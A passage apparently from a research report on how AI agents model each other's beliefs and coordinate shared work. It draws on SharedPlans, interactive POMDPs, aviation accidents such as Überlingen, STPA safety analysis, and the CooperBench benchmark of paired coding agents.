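Joint intention theory explains how partners stay committed to a goal, but it offers little on how they divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address that division with their theory of SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Both must know exactly how they will make the dessert. Neither needs the full details of the other's dish, but they must notice if both dishes need the same pan at the same time.

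When a group has a collaborative plan, its members mutually believe in a recipe, a set of steps that would accomplish the task. They intend that the whole task be done and that their partners succeed in their own steps. Each step also has its own individual or collaborative plan. Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. For example, when Kate and Dan make dinner together, Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, which doesn't commit her to any cooking but leads her to stay out of his way, help him if he gets stuck, and keep him informed.

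In the online shop, copying the addresses is like the lasagna and adding servers is like the appetizer. The database's limited connections are like the pan, since the copying job and every new server use some of them. For this part of the work, each agent needs to know little more than how many connections the other will use, and when. Deleting the old column is like the dessert, because both agents have to act, in the right order, so both need to know the steps.

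SharedPlans can also be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe, and a group may start work before settling who does what. A plan can become more partial again when a step fails and the group has to rethink it. A partner model should therefore record what the partner has not decided. If the migrator fills such a gap with its own guess, it may later mistake the guess for the scaler's plan.

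A team can also fail when a working plan exists. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance point out in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* that a team may have several working plans that are incompatible with each other. In one plan for the shop, the scaler replaces every server and then the migrator deletes the column. In another, the scaler shuts the site down for five minutes at three o'clock and the migrator deletes the column during the shutdown. Either would work, but if the migrator follows the shutdown plan when the scaler is halfway through the replacement plan, the migrator will delete the column while half the servers still need it.

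### Beliefs about beliefs

The theories of joint intention and SharedPlans don't include probabilities, so the migrator can't use them to work out how sure of the scaler it needs to be. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) provides these probabilities. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of a single agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and revises these probabilities after every action and observation.

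Other agents appear in a POMDP only as noise. The migrator could assume that one launch in ten will use the old version, but it would never learn anything about the scaler from watching it. In an *interactive* POMDP, the agent assigns probabilities to pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the world and m is a model of the partner. The model may be a simple rule of behaviour, or it may describe a partner with its own beliefs and preferences that chooses the best action given them.

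Let a be the agent's own latest action and o what it has just observed. Let c be an action the partner may have taken and w something the partner may have observed. The new probability of a pair (s′, m′) is then:

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) Σ P(c | m) · T(s, a, c, s′) · O(o | s′, a, c) · Σ W(w | s′, a, c) · τ(m, c, w, m′)

The three sums run over the earlier pairs (s, m), the partner's possible actions c, and its possible observations w. For each combination, the agent multiplies the old probability of the pair by the chance that such a partner would do c, the chance T that the two actions would turn s into s′, the chance O that the agent would then see what it saw, and the chance W that the partner would see w. The term τ is 1 if a partner described by m would be described by m′ after doing c and seeing w, and 0 otherwise. The factor β makes the results add up to 1.

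Suppose, for example, that the migrator thinks the scaler is equally likely to be informed (it believes the old column is about to be deleted) or uninformed. An informed scaler always launches the new version, while an uninformed one picks each version half the time. The migrator posts a notice about the deletion, which an uninformed scaler has a 60% chance of reading. At the same moment, the migrator sees the scaler launch a server on the new version.

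| What may have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The scaler was already informed | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| It was uninformed, chose the new version by chance, then read the notice | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| It was uninformed, chose the new version by chance, and missed the notice | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 |

The scaler is now informed in the first two cases, so the migrator's confidence that the scaler is informed rises from 50% to 0.65/0.75, or about 87%. If deleting the column now is worth 1 with an informed scaler and −19 with an uninformed one, the migrator needs to be 95% sure, so it should wait. Another notice and another launch of the new version would raise its confidence to 97%, but a direct answer from the scaler would be quicker.

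This example has one level of nesting, because the scaler has beliefs about the database but no model of the migrator. The migrator needs a second level if the scaler reasons about the migrator. For example, the scaler might launch old-version machines in a surge because it expects the migrator to check every server before deleting anything. The levels could continue forever, and no agent could then compute its beliefs exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a fixed depth. An agent at the bottom level treats the others as noise.

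The computation required grows exponentially with the depth of nested models. To predict what a modelled partner will do, the agent has to solve that partner's decision problem, which contains further models one level down. With at most M models at each level and a depth of l, the agent has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at depth one and a thousand at depth three, and even one can be very hard to solve.

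Nesting also worsens two other problems, which *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls the curses of dimensionality and history. There are many combinations of world states and partner beliefs, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. The number of partner models also grows over time. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) includes a case where one model can become six after a single step, because the partner may have made any of six observations. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) track a random sample of the possible beliefs, which reduces the number of beliefs to consider but not the number of plans.

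Reasoning more deeply about a partner doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. An agent that reasons to a fixed depth can fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply. An agent that tried to model its partner's model of it, and so on without limit, would run into the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### What an agent can leave out

A fact about a partner matters only if it could change the agent's best action. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, turned this idea into procedures and tested them on a simulated classroom. A bully deciding whether to pick on another child wants to predict how the teacher will respond. He models the teacher with three weights, which represent how much she cares about him, an onlooker and the victim. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and sum to 1, there are 66 possible teachers, each choosing among 2,401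 punishment policies.

Under behavioural equivalence, the bully merges two models if the teacher would act the same way under both. This reduced the 66 teachers to four or five, depending on the bully's own preferences. Under utility equivalence, he also merges models that predict different behaviour, provided that confusing them costs him nothing. Let U(m′ | m) be his expected payoff if he prepares for teacher m′ but actually faces teacher m. He can drop m from his list and use m′ in its place if

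U(m | m) − U(m′ | m) ≤ 0.

Only two to four models of the teacher remained once the bully ignored differences that did not affect its decisions. For example, some teachers punish the onlooker for laughing and others do not, but a bully whose onlooker will laugh in any case does not need to tell them apart. A bully who accepts a small loss can raise the loss threshold above 0 and may then need fewer models. For seven of the 66 types of bully, accepting a loss of 10% made modelling the teacher unnecessary. Another type still needed all four of its remaining models at a tolerance of 25%. How much an agent has to know about its partner therefore depends on the agent's own goals as well as on the partner.

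Two scalers that forecast traffic differently but launch the same servers at the same times are behaviourally equivalent, so the migrator doesn't need to distinguish between them. The migrator can also treat a scaler that launches servers in Dublin and one that launches them in Frankfurt as the same if its own best action is the same for both.

The agent has to work out what each candidate would do before it can merge any of them, which offsets some of these savings. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* proposes comparing only the first part of each candidate's plan, since complete plans grow exponentially with the time they cover. Merging also can't help if the true partner isn't among the candidates, or if the agents have no models of each other, as with the two on the Kubernetes cluster.

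Influence-based abstraction begins from the agent's own task instead of a list of possible partners. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, illustrate it with a waiter who may not need to know how the cook prepares a dish, only how long it will take. The agent first picks out the variables x that it has to reason about, which must include everything that directly affects its observations and rewards. It then finds each outside factor u that acts on those variables. To predict how its own part of the world will change after an action a, it needs only

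P(x′ | x, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a, u) · P(u | D),

where the sum is over the possible values of u, and D is whatever part of the agent's own history helps to predict u. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent can discard the rest of the larger problem without any loss in the quality of its decisions.

For the scaler, x includes the traffic, the servers and the columns available to them, and one important u is the deletion of the old column. The scaler needs the probability that the column will be deleted in the next hour, given the notices it has read, but not the order in which the migrator copies the addresses. However, the proof assumes that the partner follows a fixed and known policy, so the scaler would need a new prediction if the migrator changed how it works. Also, in the worst case, D is the agent's entire history, which leaves much less to gain.

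Applied informally, these tests give the two agents short lists:

| | What the migrator needs to know about the scaler | What the scaler needs to know about the migrator |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which servers run the old version; how many connections they use | Whether the old column still exists; how many connections the copying uses |
| Intentions and commitments | Whether it will launch the old version again | When it means to delete the column; whether it will ask first |
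| Abilities | How long it takes to replace every server | Whether it can restore the column, and how fast |
| Beliefs | Whether it knows that the column is about to go | Whether it knows about the emergency machines |
| Can be ignored | How it forecasts traffic; where the servers are | The order in which it copies addresses; how it checks them |

The last row holds only for this job. If the copying slowed the database whenever it reached the largest customers, the copying order would matter to the scaler.

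### From dependencies to requirements

Someone has to write down the candidate models or the variables before the formal tests can be used. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers designers a way to find them, developed for teams of people and robots. Its main tool is an interdependence analysis table, in which the designer breaks the task into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each step requires. For every way of assigning the roles, the designer then rates whether the performer can do the step reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all, and whether each teammate could provide essential help, make the step more reliable, make it more efficient or give no help.

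Each form of help that the designer decides to support determines what must be observable, predictable and directable. In one example, a robot can steer around obstacles but is unreliable at judging whether it could drive through them. A person can judge this better, so the person must be able to see the obstacle, the robot must ask for help before it goes ahead, and the person's answer must change what the robot does.

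In the shop, the step to analyse is checking that nothing will need the old column. The migrator can't do this reliably alone, because it can list the running servers but not the emergency machines. The scaler knows about those machines and could make the check reliable. For this to work, the scaler must be able to see that a deletion is pending, the migrator must predictably ask before it deletes anything, and a "no" from the scaler must stop the deletion. The migrator then no longer has to estimate what the scaler believes. A good design can remove the need for part of a partner model, which usually takes less effort than making the model more accurate.

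Johnson and colleagues used the method in a virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. At one point, they automated grasping and lifting a hose by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. This kept failing because the robot couldn't tell whether its grasp had worked, and the operator could no longer check. They then let the operator preview, alter, repeat or skip each action. Eight of the 50 sequences used in the contest's hose tasks still failed, but the team recovered every time. The contest was not a controlled test of the method, since the teams differed in many other ways, and it involved a human operator throughout. Still, the hose task illustrates how automating a step can remove help that nobody had written down.

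### Do people model each other this much?

Some psychologists hold that people coordinate with far less modelling of their partners than these theories involve. In experiments by Boaz Keysar and colleagues in the early 2000s, one person told another how to move objects around a set of shelves. Some compartments were open only on the listener's side, so the speaker couldn't see into them. When the speaker mentioned "the small candle", listeners often looked first at an even smaller candle that only they could see, and some reached for it, although they had enough information to work out that the speaker couldn't mean that one. Keysar concluded that people first interpret what they hear from their own point of view, and use what they know about the speaker mainly to correct mistakes.

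Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that much of conversation is automatic. Speakers pick up each other's words and sentence structures, which leads them to picture the situation in similar ways. For example, players describing positions in a maze tend to settle on one way of doing so without discussing it. On this account, people seldom need a separate model of what their partner knows, and build one mainly when the automatic process breaks down.

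Later experiments weakened the case that listeners start from a purely egocentric view. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell found in 2003 that listeners took account of what the speaker knew from the earliest moments, but did not completely ignore objects the speaker didn't know about. Klein and colleagues consider it reasonable in many settings to assume that others see events as you do and will react as you would, but they consider it more powerful to imagine the events from the other's point of view.

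The shortcut works for people partly because they can correct errors quickly in conversation. A speaker who sees a listener reach for the wrong candle can say so at once. The migrator would get no such warning before it deleted the column on the assumption that the scaler had read the same notices. Copies of one model may well align on vocabulary and habits without effort, but the migrator can't learn about the emergency machines that way. Agents can reasonably assume that a partner is like themselves when they choose names or take steps that are easy to undo, but they need an explicit model of the partner's information when the two have seen different things and a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

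## How do agents come to act on stale or false assumptions?

A partner that lacks a crucial piece of information often gives no sign of it. Klein and colleagues set out the resulting error, the fundamental common ground breakdown, in four steps:

1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it is supposed to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. A takes the silence as confirmation that B knows.

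In the online shop, the migrator would make this error if it deleted the old column because the scaler had not objected, when the scaler had never seen the notice.

Step 4 makes an error of probability, because silence is evidence that B is informed only if an uninformed B would probably have asked. Suppose A starts out 70% sure that B knows, and thinks an uninformed B would ask 80% of the time. If B doesn't ask, A's confidence should rise to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%. But if an uninformed B wouldn't know there was anything to ask about, it would never ask, so A should still be only 70% sure.

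A then interprets whatever B does next on the assumption that B knows. When B does something that doesn't fit, A explains it in a way that preserves the assumption, and later explanations have to build on that one. The misunderstanding grows until something happens that A can't explain away, which Klein and colleagues call a coordination surprise. They report that the usual reaction is "Is he stupid, or crazy?" Anthropic's agents reacted similarly when they took one another's interference for deliberate obstruction.

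Even a direct question may not expose a false assumption. In one flight simulation, researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing, and the airline crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

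### The flight from Dallas to Miami

Klein and colleagues' main example from airline operations is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher, who planned the route from the ground, noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead. He told the captain about the weather, agreed a new route with him, and got approval from the air traffic control centre handling the flight. He was also responsible for about 30 other aircraft, so he considered the matter settled and turned to them.

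The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on its original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller there also knew about the storms. But the controller had incomplete weather data for the region and was concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast. The original route left the aircraft stuck south of the storms, where it circled, waiting for a gap. As fuel began to run low, the crew flew through the front to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

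The second controller didn't ask about the storms because he didn't know they were the reason for the new route. The captain didn't mention them because he thought the controller had already taken them into account. The dispatcher could have explained everything, but he didn't know anyone had reopened the question.

Klein and colleagues give six reasons why teams lose common ground:

- The members have little experience of working together.
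- They have access to different data.
- They don't know the reason for an instruction.
- They don't know about each other's workload and competing priorities.
- They lose communication unexpectedly, or lack the skill to restore it.
- They don't check that messages have got through, and become confused about who knows what.

All but the first and fifth clearly apply to the Miami flight. The missing reason for the instruction seems especially relevant to AI agents, because they often receive a task from another agent in only a sentence or two. An agent that is told to keep the old column without being told why can't recognise when the reason no longer applies.

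Klein and colleagues' other example shows why a confirmation may not help. Gary had given a presentation in Scotland, and his colleague Dave was to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his assistant to send it to Dave. She sent the slides, and Dave confirmed that he had them. The day before Dave left, Gary found out that Dave didn't have the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. Klein and colleagues doubt that asking the assistant to report back would have prevented this, because she was sure what to send. They think Gary should have told her the purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session.

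### Stale beliefs, false beliefs and broken commitments

In the Miami case, the dispatcher's belief that the aircraft was on the new route was stale. It was true when he turned to his other work and became false when the second controller stepped in. The captain's belief that the second controller knew about the storms was false from the start. Neither error came from a broken commitment, as it would have if, for example, the second controller had promised to keep the aircraft clear of the storms and then dropped the plan without telling anyone.

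Each kind of error calls for a different check. The dispatcher could have corrected his belief by looking up the aircraft's current route. The captain would have had to ask what the controller knew, because the flight plan didn't show it. A broken commitment can be invisible until the work is due, because an agent that has abandoned a function may look just like one that hasn't started it yet.

Klein and colleagues treat an unannounced withdrawal as a form of the fundamental breakdown, because the remaining parties still believe the Basic Compact is in force. Those parties are likely to notice sooner when their own actions depend closely on the partner's. Everyone sees at once if a relay runner fails to take the baton, but if a coding agent never makes the changes it promised, its partner may not find out until someone combines their work.

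In the Kubernetes cluster, agent A's list of three faulty services was stale when A acted on it, because B had just created a fourth. B's reading of the image was still accurate when B used it, but went out of date about two seconds later. B's mistake was to make a copy that would be right only if nobody changed the original.

### How quickly does a reading go out of date?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose a partner changes the relevant state at random, at an average rate r, and an agent read that state a time t ago. Divide t into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of no change at all is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. The chance that the reading is out of date is therefore

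P = 1 − e^(−rt).

The rates of several partners add together, so five partners who each make six changes an hour make 30 between them.

| Age of the reading | One partner, 6 changes an hour | Five partners, 30 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% | 8% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 99% |

An agent that accepts a 5% risk of acting on an outdated value can rely on a reading for about 31 seconds with one such partner, but for only about 6 seconds with five.

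The model assumes that the reading was correct when taken, that the agent receives no news of later changes, that every change matters, and that none restores the old value. If the state is an on/off switch and each change flips it, two changes cancel out, so the chance that a ten-minute-old reading is wrong is 43% instead of 63%.

The model's least realistic assumption is that changes occur independently and at a constant rate. A coding agent may think for an hour and then save six changes within a minute. If so, a reading taken at a random moment and used a minute later will be out of date at most about 3% of the time, less often than the model predicts. But agents don't read at random moments. A failing test that leads one agent to open a file may lead another to edit it, so the reading is most likely to go out of date just when the agent needs it.

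The calculation also covers only the time up to the action. If the result has to stay right for a further time d, t + d should replace t. The canary on the cluster was due to receive traffic at the next release, so even a reading taken at the moment of action would have given B little protection.

### Process models

Safety engineers use a similar idea to explain accidents. In Nancy Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller is a person or machine, such as a pilot or an autopilot, that directs a process. It chooses each control action based on its process model, which is its picture of that process, and receives feedback about the action's effects. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, add that controllers working together also need models of their partners, any other controllers,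 and the environment.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) credits Leveson with the insight that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, rather than with the broken components that older methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees, concentrate on. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if a controller's model of the process is wrong or conflicts with another controller's model. The Kubernetes case was a small accident of this kind.

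### The collision over Überlingen

Two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigator BFU, found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence that their collision-avoidance equipment had malfunctioned.

A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft had TCAS, a system that first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues an advisory to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb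 and the other to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets an automatic warning of the conflict but can't reach Zurich by telephone |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev, which is starting to descend, and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing |
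| 21:35:03 | The Zurich controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio; the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend and assumed the Boeing was still level. Believing he had solved the problem, he moved to the next workstation to deal with a delayed Airbus. His belief about the Boeing was true when he gave his first instruction but out of date about ten seconds later. TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so he depended on the Boeing's crew to tell him about theirs. They reported it 23 seconds after receiving it, once the radio frequency was free, but their message overlapped with a call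 from the Airbus.

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight said that TCAS was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and ahead to their right. The altitude was stale, and the direction had been wrong from the start, since the Boeing was on their left. If the Boeing had stayed level, descending would have taken the Tupolev away from it. The crew did not take into account that their own advisory to climb very probably meant that the Boeing had one to descend. BFU could not determine whether the instructor was unaware of what the advisory implied about the Boeing, had reservations about TCAS, or expected the controller to be right.

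The Boeing's captain followed his advisory at once. He was on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller instruct it to descend. But his own advisory sounded during the last second of that instruction, and the BFU thinks he probably never worked out what the instruction meant for him. His copilot was away from his seat, without a headset. The crew had no other indication that the Tupolev was doing the opposite of what its TCAS advised.

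The TCAS units had data on both aircraft's positions and altitudes but not on the controller's instruction, and their design relied on both crews following the advisories. The software could reverse the two advisories if an aircraft went the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two were descending together and never met the conditions for a reversal. The software's advice to the Boeing to descend faster brought the aircraft closer in altitude.

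The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Each intervention would probably have worked without the other, as on the Kubernetes cluster.

The parties also lacked a clear rule about which instruction took priority. TCAS can work only if crews obey it even when a controller contradicts it. The Tupolev's operating manual forbade manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The international rules were incomplete and in places contradictory, which BFU counted among the causes of the accident. Both crews could have followed their instructions conscientiously and still expected different things of each other.

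Because of maintenance work, the radar system was running in a reduced mode without the visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was off for part of the evening, and the backup had a fault. The second controller on duty was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The main telephones were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller. He then did not answer three calls from Karlsruhe, very probably for that reason, in BFU's view. If so, his belief about the telephones was stale as well.

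### Searching for mismatches in advance

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP, to find such problems before an accident. They first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and who receives which feedback, and list the control actions that could be unsafe. An action may be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, continues it too long, or stops it too soon. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

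Kopeikin and colleagues give the example of a person who approves plans for a fleet of unmanned aircraft. One unsafe action is to approve a plan too late for it to serve the mission. One possible cause is that the fleet's software updates the plan so often that the person never finishes reviewing it. The approval then rests on a stale belief, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake.

Ordinary STPA offers limited guidance on controllers that must coordinate with each other, and two MIT doctoral theses propose extensions to address this. Kip Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, introduced STPA-Coordination, which adds steps for examining four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson applied it to introducing unmanned aircraft into military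 and civil flight operations, and found hazardous scenarios that were not in the official hazard analysis. He also used a companion method to re-examine a 2003 incident in Iraq in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces, and identified influences that the official investigations had not.

Kopeikin (2024) developed STPA-Teaming in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. It builds on nine dynamics that he and his colleagues had identified in collaborative control. The last column of the table applies these dynamics to AI agents.

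| Dynamic | What it involves | A wrong assumption among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their models consistent | Two agents have different ideas of what "finished" means |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other | An agent posts a notice and assumes that its peer has read it |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help complete each other's cycle of action and feedback | An agent relies on a partner to report errors, and takes silence for success |
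| Shared authority | Several controllers may take the same action | Two agents restart the same service, each thinking that it alone will |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands an action over to another | Each agent thinks that the other is now making the backups |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during the work | An agent counts on a partner's permission that has since expired |
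| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | An agent goes on obeying a former coordinator |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | An agent relies on a promise from a partner that has been replaced |
| Dynamic connectivity | Who can communicate with whom changes | An agent sends warnings to a channel that its partner has left |

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these dynamics in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. They chose the examples to demonstrate the framework, so the counts do not represent aviation as a whole. In the sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying. The framework also distinguishes controllers designed together from those that first interact in the field. Coding agents from different companies that work in one codebase are of the second kind.

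In the next part of STPA-Teaming, the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each take or not take two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst asks when each would be hazardous. The analyst then considers the order in which the controllers start and finish their actions. This covers gaps, where nobody acts, and overlaps, where more than one controller does, as well as problems with transferred or mismatched authority. Überlingen involved an overlap, because the air traffic controller and TCAS were both directing the Tupolev.

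On the Kubernetes cluster, one hazardous ordering would be that B creates the canary before A finishes its repairs. Looking for possible explanations, the analyst would find that the two agents had no lateral coordination.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Four agents with five possible actions each have more than a million combinations (2²⁰) before the analyst considers timing. Kopeikin therefore developed an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

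He tested the method on a team of manned and unmanned aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis might find something new whatever method it used. Johnson's comparisons have the same weakness, and his study of the Patriot incident also benefited from hindsight. A fairer test would give separate groups of analysts the same system and the same amount of time, and have only some of the groups use the extended method.

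### From aircraft to AI agents

Recent applications have stayed close to aviation. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to teams of people and autonomous machines in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) say in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* that this work modelled interactions between human and AI agents, including in air combat.

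Stensrud and colleagues applied STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian course that certifies people to operate up to three drones at once. The trainees alternated between running the mission and looking after the vehicles. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a peer, especially when switching roles. Frequent alerts led them to miss some cues, and they were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise or whether a drone would continue its task. The researchers recommended an interface that shows the status of each task and who has authority to give orders. Their analysis drew on two training sessions, one of them cut short by high winds, and they did not measure whether the changes reduced errors.

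The drones in that study used machine vision and built-in fallback procedures, not language models. Researchers have applied ordinary STPA to language models, but only to one system at a time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a proposed safety argument for a language-model agent and finds that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. The hazards it identifies include documents that come from different versions of the model without any indication, and governing rules that change between runs. These hazards would matter at least as much to a team of agents, but no one seems to have published an application of STPA-Coordination or STPA-Teaming to such a team.

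Applying STPA to AI agents would be difficult. STPA already takes a lot of skilled labour, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Analysts also need a list of control actions. A TCAS unit has only a few, but a coding agent with access to a command line can do almost anything the machine allows. They have to sort the agent's possible actions into groups such as "deletes shared data" or "changes an interface", and could easily leave out one that matters. Agents that create helpers during a task can also change the control structure after the analysis is finished.

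STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, either. For scenarios involving stale readings, a designer can estimate how old a reading can safely be from how often the value changes. That calculation doesn't help with a belief that was false from the start, because the belief is wrong regardless of its age.

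## Do two AI coding agents do better than one?

Hazard analysis can identify ways for two agents to fail each other, but it can't measure how often they do. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide figures for coding agents by comparing a pair with a single agent on the same task, which is to make two changes to the same code. Pairs that could only exchange messages usually did much worse than the single agent. When one agent could build on the other's finished code, pairs came close to the single agent's results and sometimes beat them.

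### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features to one version of a library. For each version, the researchers wrote the features, the tests, and a reference solution containing all the features, so the two features in a task can always be combined. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they usually touch the same code, and in 77% of tasks their separate reference solutions conflict.

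Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can't see its partner's copy, but it can send messages at any time, and they appear in the partner's prompt at the next step. When both agents finish, software merges their changes. If an ordinary merge fails, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, then uses a small language model to clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

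The first results, from January 2026, cover five models released in 2025. Both agents in a pair used the same model.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

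Khatua and colleagues summarise these results in two ways. They write in the abstract that pairs had success rates 30% lower on average, and in the body of the paper that the best pairs had a success rate of 25%, about half the solo rate. The counts support the second description better, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a little under half of their successes when working in pairs. No average of these counts comes to 30%. The mean drop is about 15 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, and the loss is 41% after an adjustment for task difficulty in the paper's appendix.

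The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks, and success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that decline would presumably happen even with perfect coordination, because four features can go wrong in more ways than two.

### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without the message channel, and the success rate hardly changed, averaging 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them. Some agents had used as much as a fifth of their actions to communicate. Messages did significantly reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models.

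The merging procedure explains part of this puzzle. With an ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20% of the time with messages and 14% without. When the software also tried its two fallback methods, both rates were 28%. The software could therefore have fixed many of the conflicts that agents worked to avoid.

The researchers' explanation is that the agents managed spatial coordination but not semantic coordination. Spatial coordination means agreeing on where each agent will edit, down to files and line numbers. Semantic coordination means agreeing on what the code should do, including details such as names, default values and data formats. Agents that coordinate only spatially can make changes that don't conflict in a file but still don't work together.

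Their main example comes from Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, which has a filter that groups a list by some attribute, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" would fall in the same group. The other had to add an option for reversing the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same function definition. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and worked out who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, each planned to include both options in the definition. But the second agent reported the case-sensitive option as on by default. The first had mentioned the right value earlier, but neither agent checked it with the other, and the task failed.

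The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The prompt included instructions to give exact file paths and line ranges, and repeated warnings about merge conflicts, but little about agreeing on behaviour. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but their changes were also mostly aimed at preventing conflicts. Instructing agents to confirm defaults and formats might have helped more.

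### Why the pairs failed

To find the underlying causes, the researchers read through 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three categories.

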